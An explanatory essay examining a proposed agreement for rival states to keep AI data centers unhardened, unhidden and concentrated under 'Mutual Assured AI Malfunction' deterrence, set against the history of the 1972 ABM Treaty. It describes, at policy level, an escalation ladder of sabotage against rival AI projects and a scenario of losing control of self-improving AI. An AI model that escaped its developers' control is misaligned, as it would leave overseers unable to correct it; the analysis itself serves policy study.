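# Agreements to keep AI data centers vulnerable: negotiated limits on hardening, hiding and dispersing AI projects

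## The proposal to keep AI data centers open to attack

Agreed vulnerability is a negotiated promise between rivals to leave something each values open to attack by the other. Applied to AI, it would commit the United States and China, or any other states racing to build advanced AI, not to bury, hide or scatter the data centers where they develop their most capable systems. No such agreement exists. The suggestion comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025), where it takes up roughly one sentence. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. The paper is mainly about superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and how states might keep one another from rushing to build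 it.

### What there is to attack

A data center is a building, or a campus of buildings, full of computers. A frontier data center, which trains AI at least as capable as any yet built, holds a very large number of specialized chips, wired closely together so that they can all work on one model. People in the field call these chips and the computing power they supply "compute". Nearly all the electricity the chips use becomes heat, so a site that draws as much power as a city needs enough cooling equipment to remove that heat.

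An AI data center's substations, transmission lines and rows of cooling units are visible from above and hard to disguise, and they take months or years to build. They are also hard to move. An owner could truck the chips away, but the chips would be useless until they reached another site with the same power and cooling in place. Hendrycks and colleagues assert that satellites can easily spot even undeclared data centers. They offer no evidence that this is easy, though it is hard to doubt for the very largest sites.

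### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Deterring a rival means making an action unattractive enough that the rival decides against it. David Abecassis explains the vocabulary in *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favors an international halt to frontier AI development. The deterring state draws a red line, an act that will bring a response, and needs a way to see when the rival crosses it. Its threat must be credible, which requires both the capability to act and the will to live with the consequences. The threat can be one of denial, which persuades the rival that the forbidden project will fail, or of punishment, which persuades the rival that even if the project succeeds, it will lose something else it cares about and end up worse off. Strategists often consider denial more stable, provided that the threat is credible.

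Hendrycks and colleagues propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), under which a state that makes a bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it is complete. The name is modeled on mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which any attacker can expect to be annihilated in return. MAIM mainly threatens to deny a rival success, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) concede this difference in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, and offer American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program as a closer parallel.

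Hendrycks and colleagues think a state would attack another state's computers because it feared two outcomes. The first is that the rival might succeed. A state with sole possession of superintelligence could develop new weapons faster than anyone else could counter them. Some of the weapons Hendrycks and colleagues imagine would undo nuclear deterrence, such as a missile defense that stops a retaliatory strike or sensors that reveal submarines in the open ocean. They call the result a strategic monopoly.

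Or the rival might lose control of what it had built. They worry most about an intelligence recursion, fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their successors. They imagine ten thousand copies of an AI that does world-class research at a hundred times human pace. Even if the copies together sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of development would fit into a year. They think an all-out attempt would by default end in loss of control. A state watching from outside would therefore find its survival in doubt whether or not the rival kept control of the new system.

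The responses they describe form an escalation ladder:

| Rung | Examples that Hendrycks and colleagues give |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Spying on developers' communications, staff and facilities |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained system), quietly degrading its training |
| Overt sabotage | Open cyberattacks on data centers or their power plants |
| Kinetic strikes | Physical attacks on the same targets |
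| Broader hostilities | Attacks on many data centers at once, threats against assets unrelated to AI |

They want states to define the rungs in advance so that nobody mistakes a limited act of sabotage for the start of a war. They consider kinetic strikes probably unnecessary and say they are not advocating attacks on anyone. But the top rung, a threat against assets unrelated to AI, is a threat of punishment, which a state would use when denial had stopped working.

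In their view, nobody has to set this regime up. MAIM is "the default" because states already have the motive and the means to sabotage rival AI projects. No defense can currently protect an above-ground data center from hypersonic missiles. Burying one would add years and enormous cost, and would still leave it exposed to hackers, disloyal insiders and sabotage during construction. A single rival that finds the risk unacceptable is enough to bring a project down. States therefore need only a shared recognition of their position, not lengthy treaty negotiations.

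### One sentence about fortifications

Hendrycks and colleagues use Cold War history to explain why states should negotiate over vulnerability even if it is the default. The superpowers came to see that missile defenses could upset a balance that rested on each side's exposure to attack, and in 1972 they signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which tightly restricted such defenses. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that hardening a huge data center may be prohibitive and unwise, but that mere rumors of a rival trying it could cause alarm. They therefore propose that "formal understandings not to pursue such fortifications help keep the standoff steady," and turn to other measures in the next sentence.

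Hendrycks and colleagues do not say who would sign, which data centers the promise would cover, or how much hardening would count as fortification. They also do not explain how either side would check this particular promise, or what would follow a violation. "Formal understandings" could mean a ratified treaty or an exchange of letters. The analogy to the 1972 treaty does not settle these questions. That treaty dealt with interceptors, weapons that shoot down incoming missiles, while the sentence about AI seems to concern burial. Missile defenses around a data center would serve the same purpose as burying it, but it is unclear whether the understanding would forbid them.

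Their stated reason is also odd. If burying data centers is as hopeless as they claim a page earlier, neither side gives anything up by promising not to do it, and the promise does little beyond quieting rumors. It would start to matter if burial became practical, but then each side would also have something to gain by breaking it.

Six months later the wording was, if anything, softer. Hendrycks and Khoja write that MAIM recommends, among other things, that states avoid hardening AI development against sabotage "in ways that could be seen as a drastic escalation". A state could follow that advice on its own, without any understanding with other states. The test is now how the hardening looks to a rival, so some hardening is apparently acceptable. But they argue that a state that hardens its projects anyway, ignoring intermediate escalations and demands for negotiation, would confirm its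 belligerent intentions, and that others could then justifiably consider "sober next steps". They add that minimal forms of MAIM require no new treaties, while more stable forms include verification and enforcement.

Wildeford and Delaney, of the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, criticize MAIM in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. They mention in passing that if the United States chose to uphold the regime, it might go as far as intentionally making its AI vulnerable to attack. The most complete version of the proposal in this debate is a comment below their essay by a reader who defends MAIM. The reader suggests that states that value mutual vulnerability might agree to keep their compute centralized even when they no longer have to. They might also disclose how much they have, where it is and what it is doing, and leave it unhardened. The comment lists ways a state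 could subvert the regime. One of them is to threaten all-out retaliation for any sabotage, which rules on how data centers are built would not catch.

### Hardening, concealment and dispersal

To stop an AI project, attackers have to find its sites, seriously damage them, and do this at enough sites that the project can't continue at the rest. Hardening makes sites more difficult to damage, concealment makes them more difficult to find, and dispersal increases the number of sites they must hit.

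Hardening, hiding and dispersing a project can each lower an attacker's chance of success. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has a 90 percent chance of locating a project's only site and a 90 percent chance of disabling it once located. The overall chance of success is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent. If the owner buries the site and the chance of disabling it falls to 30 percent, the overall chance falls to 27 percent. If the owner instead hides the site and the chance of locating it falls to 30 percent, the overall chance is also 27 percent. If the owner instead divides the project among four sites, each as exposed as the original and able to complete the project alone, the attacker has to locate and disable all four. The chance of that is 0.81 to the fourth power, or about 43 percent, if the attempts are independent.

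A large excavation takes years and is difficult to miss, so a rival has warning of hardening. The commenter quoted above thinks a single state could enforce a ban on hardening by threatening to sabotage any project that starts building a large underground data center. Once the site is finished, the rival still knows where it is and roughly what it would take to destroy it, but can no longer expect to stop the project by modest means. It can use heavier weapons, or it can threaten something other than the data center, which Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to do against a buried project. Either choice escalates the confrontation and moves it away from denial. This seems to be the best argument for an agreement on hardening, and a better one than rumor control.

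*Correction: the last sentence above is garbled. It should read: "That is the best argument for an agreement on hardening, and a better one than rumor control."*

Concealment is harmful because a state that destroys every site it knows about may still have missed the one that mattered, and it cannot estimate how likely that is. Concealment also undermines promises to limit hardening and dispersal, because nobody can check how deep undiscovered sites are or how many exist. Dispersal is less harmful in one respect, because an owner left with one site out of four has lost most of its compute and will progress more slowly. But it forces the attacker to strike many targets, which Hendrycks and colleagues place on the top rung of their escalation ladder. It is also hard to tell whether dispersal is meant to protect against attack, because companies have commercial reasons to build wherever they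 can get power.

The sentence about fortifications covers only hardening. Hendrycks and colleagues address concealment separately, through inspections and a comparison with the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed observation flights. Their only comment on dispersal is that AI-assisted inspections could help in a "far future" when AI development needs less centralization. They also want large data centers located far from cities so that a strike would harm fewer civilians, which presumably makes the threat of a strike more credible.

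### Doubts about the threat itself

An agreement to keep data centers vulnerable preserves the threat of attack, so it is useful only to the extent that the threat is. Wildeford and Delaney object that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, while AI advances in small steps, so a state can approach superintelligence without ever giving its rival an obvious moment to act. Abecassis adds that a red line at intelligence recursion comes very late, because a company may legitimately use AI to write software, which is already close to autonomous AI research.

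Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to disrupt it. They also argue that vague lines can deter. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems willing to test where the threshold lies. This example gives their argument limited support, because a blackout is a discrete event, unlike a gradual improvement in AI research. Abecassis would draw the line earlier, at chip fabrication or at the concentration of compute in data centers. This is hard to reconcile with agreed vulnerability, which depends on compute staying concentrated.

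In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold (2025) doubts that states can see enough of rival AI projects for deterrence to work. He imagines the United States seeing China stockpile chips for a national cloud service, mistaking this for a sprint to superintelligence, and attacking. A state could also make the opposite error and miss a rival's new algorithm that needs few chips. Arnold cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility would be a problem in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM, which is true but does not make a mistaken attack less likely. Keeping data centers in plain view would help with part of Arnold's problem, because states could see where the chips are, but not what they are computing.

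It is also unclear whether sabotage would stop AI projects. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis has seen, the two sides slowed each other down but carried on, though he admits that the sample is small.

Oscar Delaney has tried to put numbers on all this. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an essay of December 2025, takes the case in which the United States leads and China does the sabotaging, and breaks the argument into three premises:

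- China expects near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70 percent).
- Given that, China attacks American AI projects and delays them by at least six months (about 60 percent).
- Given both, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (about 60 percent).

In support of the first premise, Delaney cites the chance that automated research turns a small lead into a decisive one, but he notes that even a superintelligence might struggle to neutralize every nuclear weapon. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, raises the related doubt that a state that built human-level AI might fail to convert it into wealth and power. On the second premise, Delaney weighs China's distrust of American intentions against its fear of escalation. On the third, he expects the American public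 to care more about avoiding nuclear war than about winning supremacy, but he allows that hawks might prevail.

Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25 percent, which Delaney presents as the chance that these dynamics slow AI by six months or more. The figure does not quite match his definitions. His second premise already includes a six-month delay, so his numbers imply about a 42 percent chance of a delay that long. The 25 percent is the chance that the delay happens and Washington then gives way. The second premise also excludes cases where the threat works so well that China never has to act on it, which is strange for an estimate of deterrence. These are one informed person's guesses, and the product is best taken as a sign that a careful analyst finds MAIM possible but rather unlikely.

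Among Delaney's reasons for doubting the third premise is that the United States might race on despite attacks if it could continue in hardened underground data centers or train models across many sites. An agreement would rule out both options. Delaney therefore recommends preemptive hardening and investment in distributed training to readers who would rather see the United States race than accept MAIM. Under the agreement, whichever country is ahead would have to give up the measures that might let it win.

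### Where the diplomacy stands

American and Chinese officials have begun to talk about AI, but on matters other than this proposal. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks, according to CNAS. On September 20 the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. The talks left out controls on chip exports, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry described a first AI dialogue held within the two countries' trade consultations.

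A three-day summit in Washington followed. On September 26 the two governments announced a channel for AI-related incidents and faster work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) described the meeting as one without major breakthroughs. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that no public statement explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

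Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterward that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, AsiaOne reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In Shenzhen, Trump also spoke against global AI regulation, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The same week, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centers.

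Neither government appears to have announced results from the dialogue planned for November. No government appears to have publicly proposed any limit on burying, hiding or scattering data centers. Trump and Xi, who still have tariffs to settle, plan to meet next in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

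## The 1972 ABM Treaty and its acceptance of mutual vulnerability

Hendrycks and colleagues support their sentence about fortifications with one precedent, the ABM Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union each promised to leave nearly all of its territory undefended against the other's nuclear missiles. The treaty is good evidence that rivals can agree to stay vulnerable, but a much weaker guide to what they should leave vulnerable.

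### Why missile defense looked dangerous

Nuclear deterrence depends on a second-strike force, meaning weapons that would survive a first attack and could retaliate. *The motivations and unintended consequences of the US pursuit of missile defense* (Sankaran, 2025) explains that during the Cold War each superpower wanted to be very sure it could absorb a first strike and still answer with overwhelming force. A government with that confidence does not need to strike first out of fear. Missile defense undermines that confidence because a country that strikes first would then need to intercept only the weapons its rival has left.

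To illustrate the problem with invented numbers, suppose states A and B have 1,000 warheads each, and a surprise attack by either would destroy 90 percent of the other's. B then builds 100 interceptors, each with an 80 percent chance of stopping one warhead.

| | Warheads A launches | Warheads B stops | Warheads that land on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A strikes first | 1,000 | 80 | 920 |
| A retaliates after B strikes first | 100 | 80 | 20 |

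Twenty nuclear explosions would be a catastrophe, and a calm government in B would not choose them. But a government convinced that war was coming anyway would compare 20 explosions if it struck first with 920 if it waited. Without the interceptors, it would have compared 100 with 1,000. Striking first would still have meant fewer explosions, but 100 are enough to wreck a large country. A can make the same calculation, so it has its own reason to fire before B does.

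A can also build more weapons. To land 100 warheads after B's attack, A now needs 180 to survive. If only a tenth survive, it needs an arsenal of 1,800. A would therefore build 800 more warheads in response to B's 100 interceptors, and B will see them as a threat to its own missiles. A would need no new warheads if it could instead protect its existing ones, in stronger silos or on submarines, so that 18 percent survive.

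There is good evidence that one side's missile defenses spurred the other to build more weapons. In the 1960s the Soviet Union had only a primitive missile defense, but American planners prepared for a "greater than expected" one, better than the high-end intelligence estimates. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, said in 1967 that it made little difference what the evidence indicated. Sankaran reports that by the late 1960s this planning had produced an arsenal able to destroy 50 percent of the Soviet population and 80 percent of Soviet industry, although the Pentagon had judged 20 percent of the population and 50 percent of industry sufficient. The Pentagon's research chief told the Senate in 1968 that missiles carrying several independently aimed warheads were a way to stay ahead of whatever the Soviets might do. The argument that defenses tempt a country to strike first remains theoretical,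 because neither superpower ever had a defense good enough to create that temptation.

### What the two governments promised

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) in Moscow on May 26, 1972. In Article I, each side promises not to deploy a defense of its national territory or "provide a base for such a defense", meaning the groundwork for one. The State Department (1972), explaining the text to Nixon, gave the example of radars that could later support a nationwide system, even if a side had deployed them for another purpose.

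Article II defines an anti-ballistic missile system by its function, countering long-range missiles in flight, and adds that such systems "currently" consist of interceptors, launchers and radars. The negotiators were worried about future inventions, so they agreed in a companion document, the *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972), that defenses "based on other physical principles" would be a subject for further discussion and agreement. In 1985 the Reagan administration, which wanted to put defenses in space, used this provision to argue that the treaty allowed it to develop and test such systems until the two sides had settled on limits. Podvig (2000), in *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia*, credits the US Senate more than Soviet protests with defeating this reading, because senators would not let a president reinterpret a treaty without their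 consent.

Under the exceptions in Article III, each side could defend two areas, one around its capital and one around a field of intercontinental missile silos, with at most 100 interceptors in each. Each area could extend at most 150 kilometers from its center, covering less than 1 percent of the territory of the United States, and the two centers had to be at least 1,300 kilometers apart. A 1974 protocol cut the allowance to one area each. The Soviet Union kept Moscow and the United States kept a missile field near Grand Forks, North Dakota, but each could switch once to the other kind of area. The United States also had to give up a second site it had begun building in Montana.

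Article V bans the development, testing and deployment of missile defenses based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. It also forbids launchers that can fire several interceptors at once or reload rapidly. A state restricted to fixed, single-shot launchers cannot easily go from 100 interceptors to 500 quickly, and its rival can count them.

Article VI covers equipment built for purposes other than missile defense. Both countries had thousands of anti-aircraft missiles that they could have tried to upgrade, so the article prohibits giving other weapons the ability to counter long-range missiles or testing them "in an ABM mode". It also requires new early-warning radars to be located on the edge of the country and face outward, where they can detect an attack but are badly placed to guide interceptors over the interior. The agreed statements add a limit on phased-array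 radars, which steer their beams electronically and are well suited to missile defense. The product of such a radar's power and antenna area may not exceed three million watt-square meters, unless the radar is used to track objects in space.

Under Article XII, each side checked the other's compliance using national technical means (its own satellites and other remote sensors). Neither could interfere with the other's sensors or use "deliberate concealment measures" to defeat them, though ordinary construction practices could continue. Article XIII created a Standing Consultative Commission, in which either government could raise suspicions, volunteer information and propose amendments. The treaty had no end date, but either party could leave on six months' notice.

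While both governments wanted the commission to work, it helped settle questions such as what counted as testing in an ABM mode. It had more trouble separating the long-range defenses that the treaty limited from the shorter-range ones that it did not. In talks that began in 1993, Washington proposed to exempt any system not tested against a target faster than 5 kilometers per second. Moscow also wanted to cap the speed of the interceptors at 3 kilometers per second. In January 1995, while the talks continued, the United States declared its new THAAD interceptor compliant, reversing its earlier finding. According to Podvig, the protocols that the two sides signed in 1997 did not settle how to treat the fastest interceptors.

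### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The best-known violation of the treaty was an early-warning radar near the Siberian city of Krasnoyarsk. *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002) recounts that the Soviet government approved it in September 1979 as part of a new series of such radars. Article VI allowed early-warning radars only on the periphery of a country's territory, facing outward. The Krasnoyarsk radar was 479 feet long, stood more than 450 miles from the nearest border, and pointed northeast across Soviet territory, according to *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*, a press report in the CIA's files.

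The United States accused the Soviet Union of violating the treaty in 1983. The Soviets replied that the radar was for tracking objects in space, and that such radars were exempt from the size limit. The US government did not believe them, and many Americans suspected that the radar was meant for missile defense, which would be a worse violation than putting a warning radar in the wrong place. Twenty senators wrote to Reagan that the inland site reduced warning time by at least six minutes and lay near important missile fields, which suggested that the radar would direct interceptors in battle.

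They were right that the radar violated the treaty but wrong about its purpose. In Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019), Michael Krepon, a historian of arms control, draws on the account of two former Soviet experts to explain that the radar was for early warning. The lawful sites in the far north had harsh weather and no infrastructure, so the military chose a cheaper place inland and prepared the space-tracking story as cover. In December 1986 the Soviet official Vitaly Katayev conceded in an internal note, which George Washington University has published, that the radar contradicted Article VI. Moscow had little need for the radar, which would have closed a gap that only certain American submarine missiles could exploit, and Podvig considers these a very unlikely weapon for a disarming first strike.

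In July 1988 Colin Powell, then national security adviser, sent Reagan a staff paper on whether to declare the Soviet radar a "material breach", the legal step that would have allowed the United States to suspend the treaty. Powell's *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* reported that the president's advisers were split. According to the staff paper, everyone agreed that the radar rule mattered because such radars take years to build, so a ban on them gives warning that a rival is preparing a national defense. But no agency had proposed suspending any part of the treaty, and the government had no specific military response it wanted to make. Both options in the paper relied on refusing to sign new arms treaties until the Soviets had dealt with the radar.

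Moscow first offered that summer to dismantle the radar if Washington would observe the treaty for another nine or ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*. A formal review of the treaty in Geneva ended in August without a solution. Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted a treaty reducing long-range weapons, promised in September 1989 to take the radar down without conditions. The next month his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, publicly admitted the violation. Dismantling began in May 1990, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990).

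The United States found the violation while the radar was still unfinished and got it reversed without leaving the treaty, though this took about seven years. The delay was tolerable because the radar couldn't defend anything without interceptors, and the Soviets would have needed many more years to build the rest of a national system. A dispute over a buried data center might have to be settled much sooner, because the owner could finish the building and train a model in it while diplomats were still arguing about its purpose. Misreading the other side's intentions could also be more dangerous. The senators sent a stern letter after mistaking a cost-saving measure for preparation for nuclear war, but under MAIM a similar mistake could lead to an attack on the site.

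### Did the superpowers accept their vulnerability?

Hendrycks and colleagues rely on the traditional account, in which the superpowers came to accept their vulnerability, and there is a serious case for it. Thomas Schelling, an economist who shaped the theory of arms control, argued that both sides would be safer if neither could escape retaliation. Cameron (2020) judges that the agreements of 1972 fit this vision well. One froze missile launchers at rough parity, which made a disarming first strike extremely difficult, and the ABM Treaty left both homelands open to devastating retaliation. Krepon adds that by restricting radars and interceptors, the superpowers showed each other that they accepted national vulnerability, which he calls a necessary condition for later deep cuts in offensive weapons. When the Soviets signed the START I treaty reducing those weapons in 1991, they declared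 that it could survive only if both sides complied with the ABM Treaty.

The superpowers often behaved as though they had not accepted mutual vulnerability. Brendan Green, in *The Revolution that Failed* (2020), starts from the theory of the nuclear revolution, which holds that further competition is pointless once both arsenals can survive an attack. Yet the United States bought weapons suited to destroying Soviet missiles in their silos, a capability called counterforce, and planned for a long nuclear war. It also tried from time to time to acquire missile and civil defenses for its population. Green describes a decade of arms talks that produced little more than very high ceilings on weapons, though he allows that the ABM Treaty may be an exception. Lieber and Press, in *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020), likewise ask why the superpowers raced so feverishly under mutual assured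 destruction.

Not all of these critics deny that the superpowers were vulnerable. In a separate article in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, Lieber and Press write that the conventional view of nuclear stalemate was correct for the later decades of the Cold War. Green thinks the stalemate was more delicate, and that governments had strategic reasons to keep testing it. Defenders of the theory have usually blamed domestic politics instead, arguing that military organizations and hawkish factions pushed governments into pointless programs. Perkovich (2021), in *Nuclear Revolution Theory Survives Attack*, complains that Green has refuted a straw man. The dispute is partly about the theory's purpose, since Green himself says that its advocates used it mainly to criticize American policy, not to explain it.

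The strongest evidence against the traditional account comes from the negotiations, which John Maurer reconstructs in *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018). Nixon's defense secretary, Melvin Laird, and his deputy, David Packard, believed that American electronics and computing would eventually produce a far better missile defense than anything the Soviets could build. In 1969 they proposed Safeguard, a system with a dozen sites. The Senate approved its first phase only after the vice president broke a tie, and by that fall Laird and Packard had concluded that Congress would not pay for the rest. They then supported strict limits on missile defense, which would hold the Soviets to whatever level Congress would allow the United States.

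When Congress later seemed willing to fund more sites, Laird and Packard regretted the offer. In 1971 the Defense Department demanded four American sites for each Soviet one. It then proposed putting thousands of short-range interceptors beside American silos while limiting the Soviets to defending Moscow. Nixon and Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, concluded that the Soviets would accept only equal limits. Still, the final text allowed research on advanced defenses and included a right to withdraw, which suited officials who hoped to build a larger system one day. Officials who thought missile defense inherently dangerous, such as Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation, got firm limits immediately. Maurer argues that the compromise worked because the two groups had different time horizons.

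Soviet motives are harder to establish, because the archives are thinner. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) describes Moscow's position in the 1980s as partly tactical, since a Soviet idea of stability based on preserving mutual vulnerability served to constrain Reagan's nuclear buildup. Moscow's attachment to mutual vulnerability was also not permanent. In October 1991 Gorbachev said he was ready to discuss American proposals for limited defenses, and three months later Boris Yeltsin offered to build a global defense jointly with the United States.

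Maurer's evidence undercuts the claim that Washington signed because it had come to believe in mutual vulnerability. Some officials did believe in it, but others were buying time. How much the treaty changed is also unclear, because Congress had nearly refused to fund even the first phase of Safeguard. The mixed motives are partly encouraging for an agreement on AI, since governments did not have to share a philosophy to sign in 1972 or to keep the limits for decades. The United States might accept a ban on burying data centers because it feared that China could dig faster, or because American companies refused to pay for bunkers. But a government that signed for such a reason would presumably want to reconsider once the reason no longer applied.

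### Exposed cities and exposed data centers

Under the ABM Treaty, each superpower left its cities and industry open to attack but could still protect the weapons it would use to retaliate, by hardening silos or hiding submarines. Article III even allowed interceptors around missile silos, and the United States chose to use its one permitted site for that. The Interim Agreement on offensive weapons, signed alongside the treaty, capped missile submarines but left room for more of them. According to Aerospace Corporation (2021), the United States could go from 656 submarine missile launchers to 710 by retiring 54 older launchers on land, and the Soviets could go from 740 to 950 by replacing older launchers on land or on submarines. Both could therefore trade some missiles in known places for missiles that were much harder to find. The equivalent in the invented example is A protecting its warheads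 instead of building 800 more.

An agreement against hardening AI projects would expose the object of the dispute itself, the data center, rather than cities. Destroying Moscow would not have made the United States safer, and the threat to do it made sense only as a way to prevent war. An attack on a data center, however, might remove the danger that the attacker fears. This makes the threat easier to believe, which Hendrycks and colleagues would count as an advantage, but it also makes the attack more tempting, which is a bad sign by the standards of 1972. An unprotected AI project resembles the large missiles in fixed silos that arms controllers of the period disliked because an accurate first strike could destroy them. They approved of submarines because submarines could survive such a strike.

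The resemblance is imperfect because a data center is not itself a weapon that a government could launch at its rival in a crisis, and losing one would not disarm the government. Hendrycks and colleagues present MAIM as an additional vulnerability on top of mutual assured destruction, so a state whose data center was wrecked would still have its nuclear-armed submarines. That ought to make an attacker careful, whether or not the state had explicitly threatened to retaliate for sabotage.

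The 1972 treaty covered interceptors but not burial, so either superpower could have dug shelters for its whole population without breaking it. An AI agreement that copied its terms literally would let owners bury their data centers as deep as they liked. The ABM Treaty is therefore not a precedent for a ban on burial, though such a ban is reasonable to propose.

Much of the treaty's drafting would still be useful. A limit on hardening could define what it forbids by function, as Article II did, so that it would also cover new methods of protection. It could restrict the slowest and most visible part of the work, which was the large radar in 1972 and would probably be the excavation for a buried data center. The Krasnoyarsk case also favors rules about location and construction over rules about purpose, because American officials misjudged what the radar was for but could prove the violation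 from where it stood and which way it faced. A new agreement could copy the bans on concealment and on interfering with satellites almost word for word, and it could set up a similar commission.

An AI agreement could not tolerate cheating the way the ABM Treaty could. In 1972 the United States had 656 missile launchers on 41 submarines, and some of the missiles already carried several warheads. If the Soviet Union had secretly increased its interceptors around Moscow from 100 to 200, it would still have faced far more warheads than it could stop. The fear behind MAIM is that one surviving project could be enough to win, so a single hidden or buried site could defeat the purpose of an AI agreement even if every other data center complied.

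## The US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty in 2002

The ABM Treaty ended because the United States lawfully withdrew in June 2002, not because of cheating. President George W. Bush's stated reason was a danger from countries and groups that had never signed the treaty. Such a withdrawal would be a harder problem for an agreement on data centers than a violation like the Krasnoyarsk radar, because inspections cannot prevent it.

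### The exit clause

Article XV of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* allowed either party to withdraw if it decided that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject matter had jeopardized its supreme interests. The withdrawing party had to give six months' notice and identify those events.

The party that wanted to leave decided for itself whether events justified withdrawal, and it could cite events that the other party had not caused. The other party could object but had no veto, and no court reviewed the reasons. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 has a nearly identical clause with three months' notice, which North Korea invoked in 2003. Governments insist on such clauses because few would sign a permanent promise about their own defense without one.

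### From a warning to a withdrawal

The case for leaving the treaty took shape in July 1998, when the Commission to Assess the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States published its *Executive Summary*. The nine commissioners, led by former defense secretary Donald Rumsfeld, concluded unanimously that North Korea or Iran could build missiles able to do major damage to the United States within about five years of deciding to do so, and Iraq within ten. They warned that the United States might not know about such a decision for several of those years. They also estimated that light versions of one North Korean missile might fly 10,000 kilometers, far enough to reach Phoenix.

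Official forecasts had been less alarming than the commissioners' report. Robert Gates, a former CIA director who reviewed the intelligence agencies' 1995 estimate, expected no home-grown intercontinental missile threat from the developing world before 2010, according to PBS. But six weeks after the report, North Korea fired a three-stage rocket over Japan, which made the commissioners look prescient.

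They look less so now, since North Korea first successfully tested an intercontinental missile in 2017, and the Arms Control Association's *Rumsfeld Reprise* calls the report "spectacularly wrong about its principal premise". Strictly speaking, though, the forecast is hard to refute, because the commissioners counted five years from a decision that Washington might not detect. A treaty partner can do little to counter such an argument, because anyone who accepts it would expect to find no evidence.

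In the *National Missile Defense Act of 1999*, Congress made it national policy to defend the whole country against "limited" missile attack as soon as technology allowed, which Article I of the treaty prohibited. The act also called for more negotiated cuts in Russia's nuclear forces, although the two aims conflicted. *Looking Back* (Thielmann, 2009) describes the act as an important step toward withdrawal, which its sponsors wanted, though it authorized no programs and provided no money. President Clinton signed it but said he would decide on deployment a year later. According to the Arms Control Association, his four criteria were cost, technology, the state of the threat and arms control.

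Clinton's officials then asked Russia to amend the treaty to allow 100 interceptors in Alaska, which could cover all fifty states but would be outside the areas the treaty allowed. Russia refused, and in September 2000 Clinton left the decision on deployment to his successor.

Bush made Rumsfeld his defense secretary and had little interest in adjusting the treaty's limits. His administration argued that a treaty that kept the country from addressing "today's threat" could not serve its interests, according to *The United States' Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty* (2002), a law journal article. Bush and Vladimir Putin discussed the treaty at several meetings in 2001 but did not agree on a replacement. Bush reportedly telephoned Putin on December 7 to warn him, according to the Arms Control Association, and gave formal notice on December 13. The treaty lapsed six months later, on June 13, 2002.

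### A threat from outside the treaty

The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty* reproduces the diplomatic notes that the United States sent to Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. American officials wrote that "a number of state and non-state entities" had acquired or were seeking weapons of mass destruction, and that several states were developing long-range missiles. They did not name any of these states or entities. They described relations with Russia as cooperative and did not accuse it of anything.

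Bush's own remarks relied on the attacks of September 11, three months earlier. Those attacks had little connection to the subject matter of the treaty, since the attackers used hijacked airliners, which no missile defense would have stopped. The missile programs in North Korea and Iran were a better ground for withdrawal. The choice of grounds made no practical difference, because Article XV let the United States judge for itself whether they were sufficient.

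The treaty's weakness would have existed under any president. A country without defenses is exposed to anyone with a missile, not only to its treaty partner. An interceptor that can hit a North Korean warhead can also hit a Russian one on a similar path, so the United States could not protect its territory from North Korea without breaking its promise to Russia. Keeping that promise put the United States at greater risk each time a country outside the treaty came closer to having a long-range missile, even if both parties complied fully.

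Clinton's officials argued to Moscow that a small defense might stop a few North Korean missiles and still be ineffective against Russia's thousands of warheads. This argument was weaker when applied to China, which then had only about 20 missiles able to reach the continental United States and no treaty to invoke.

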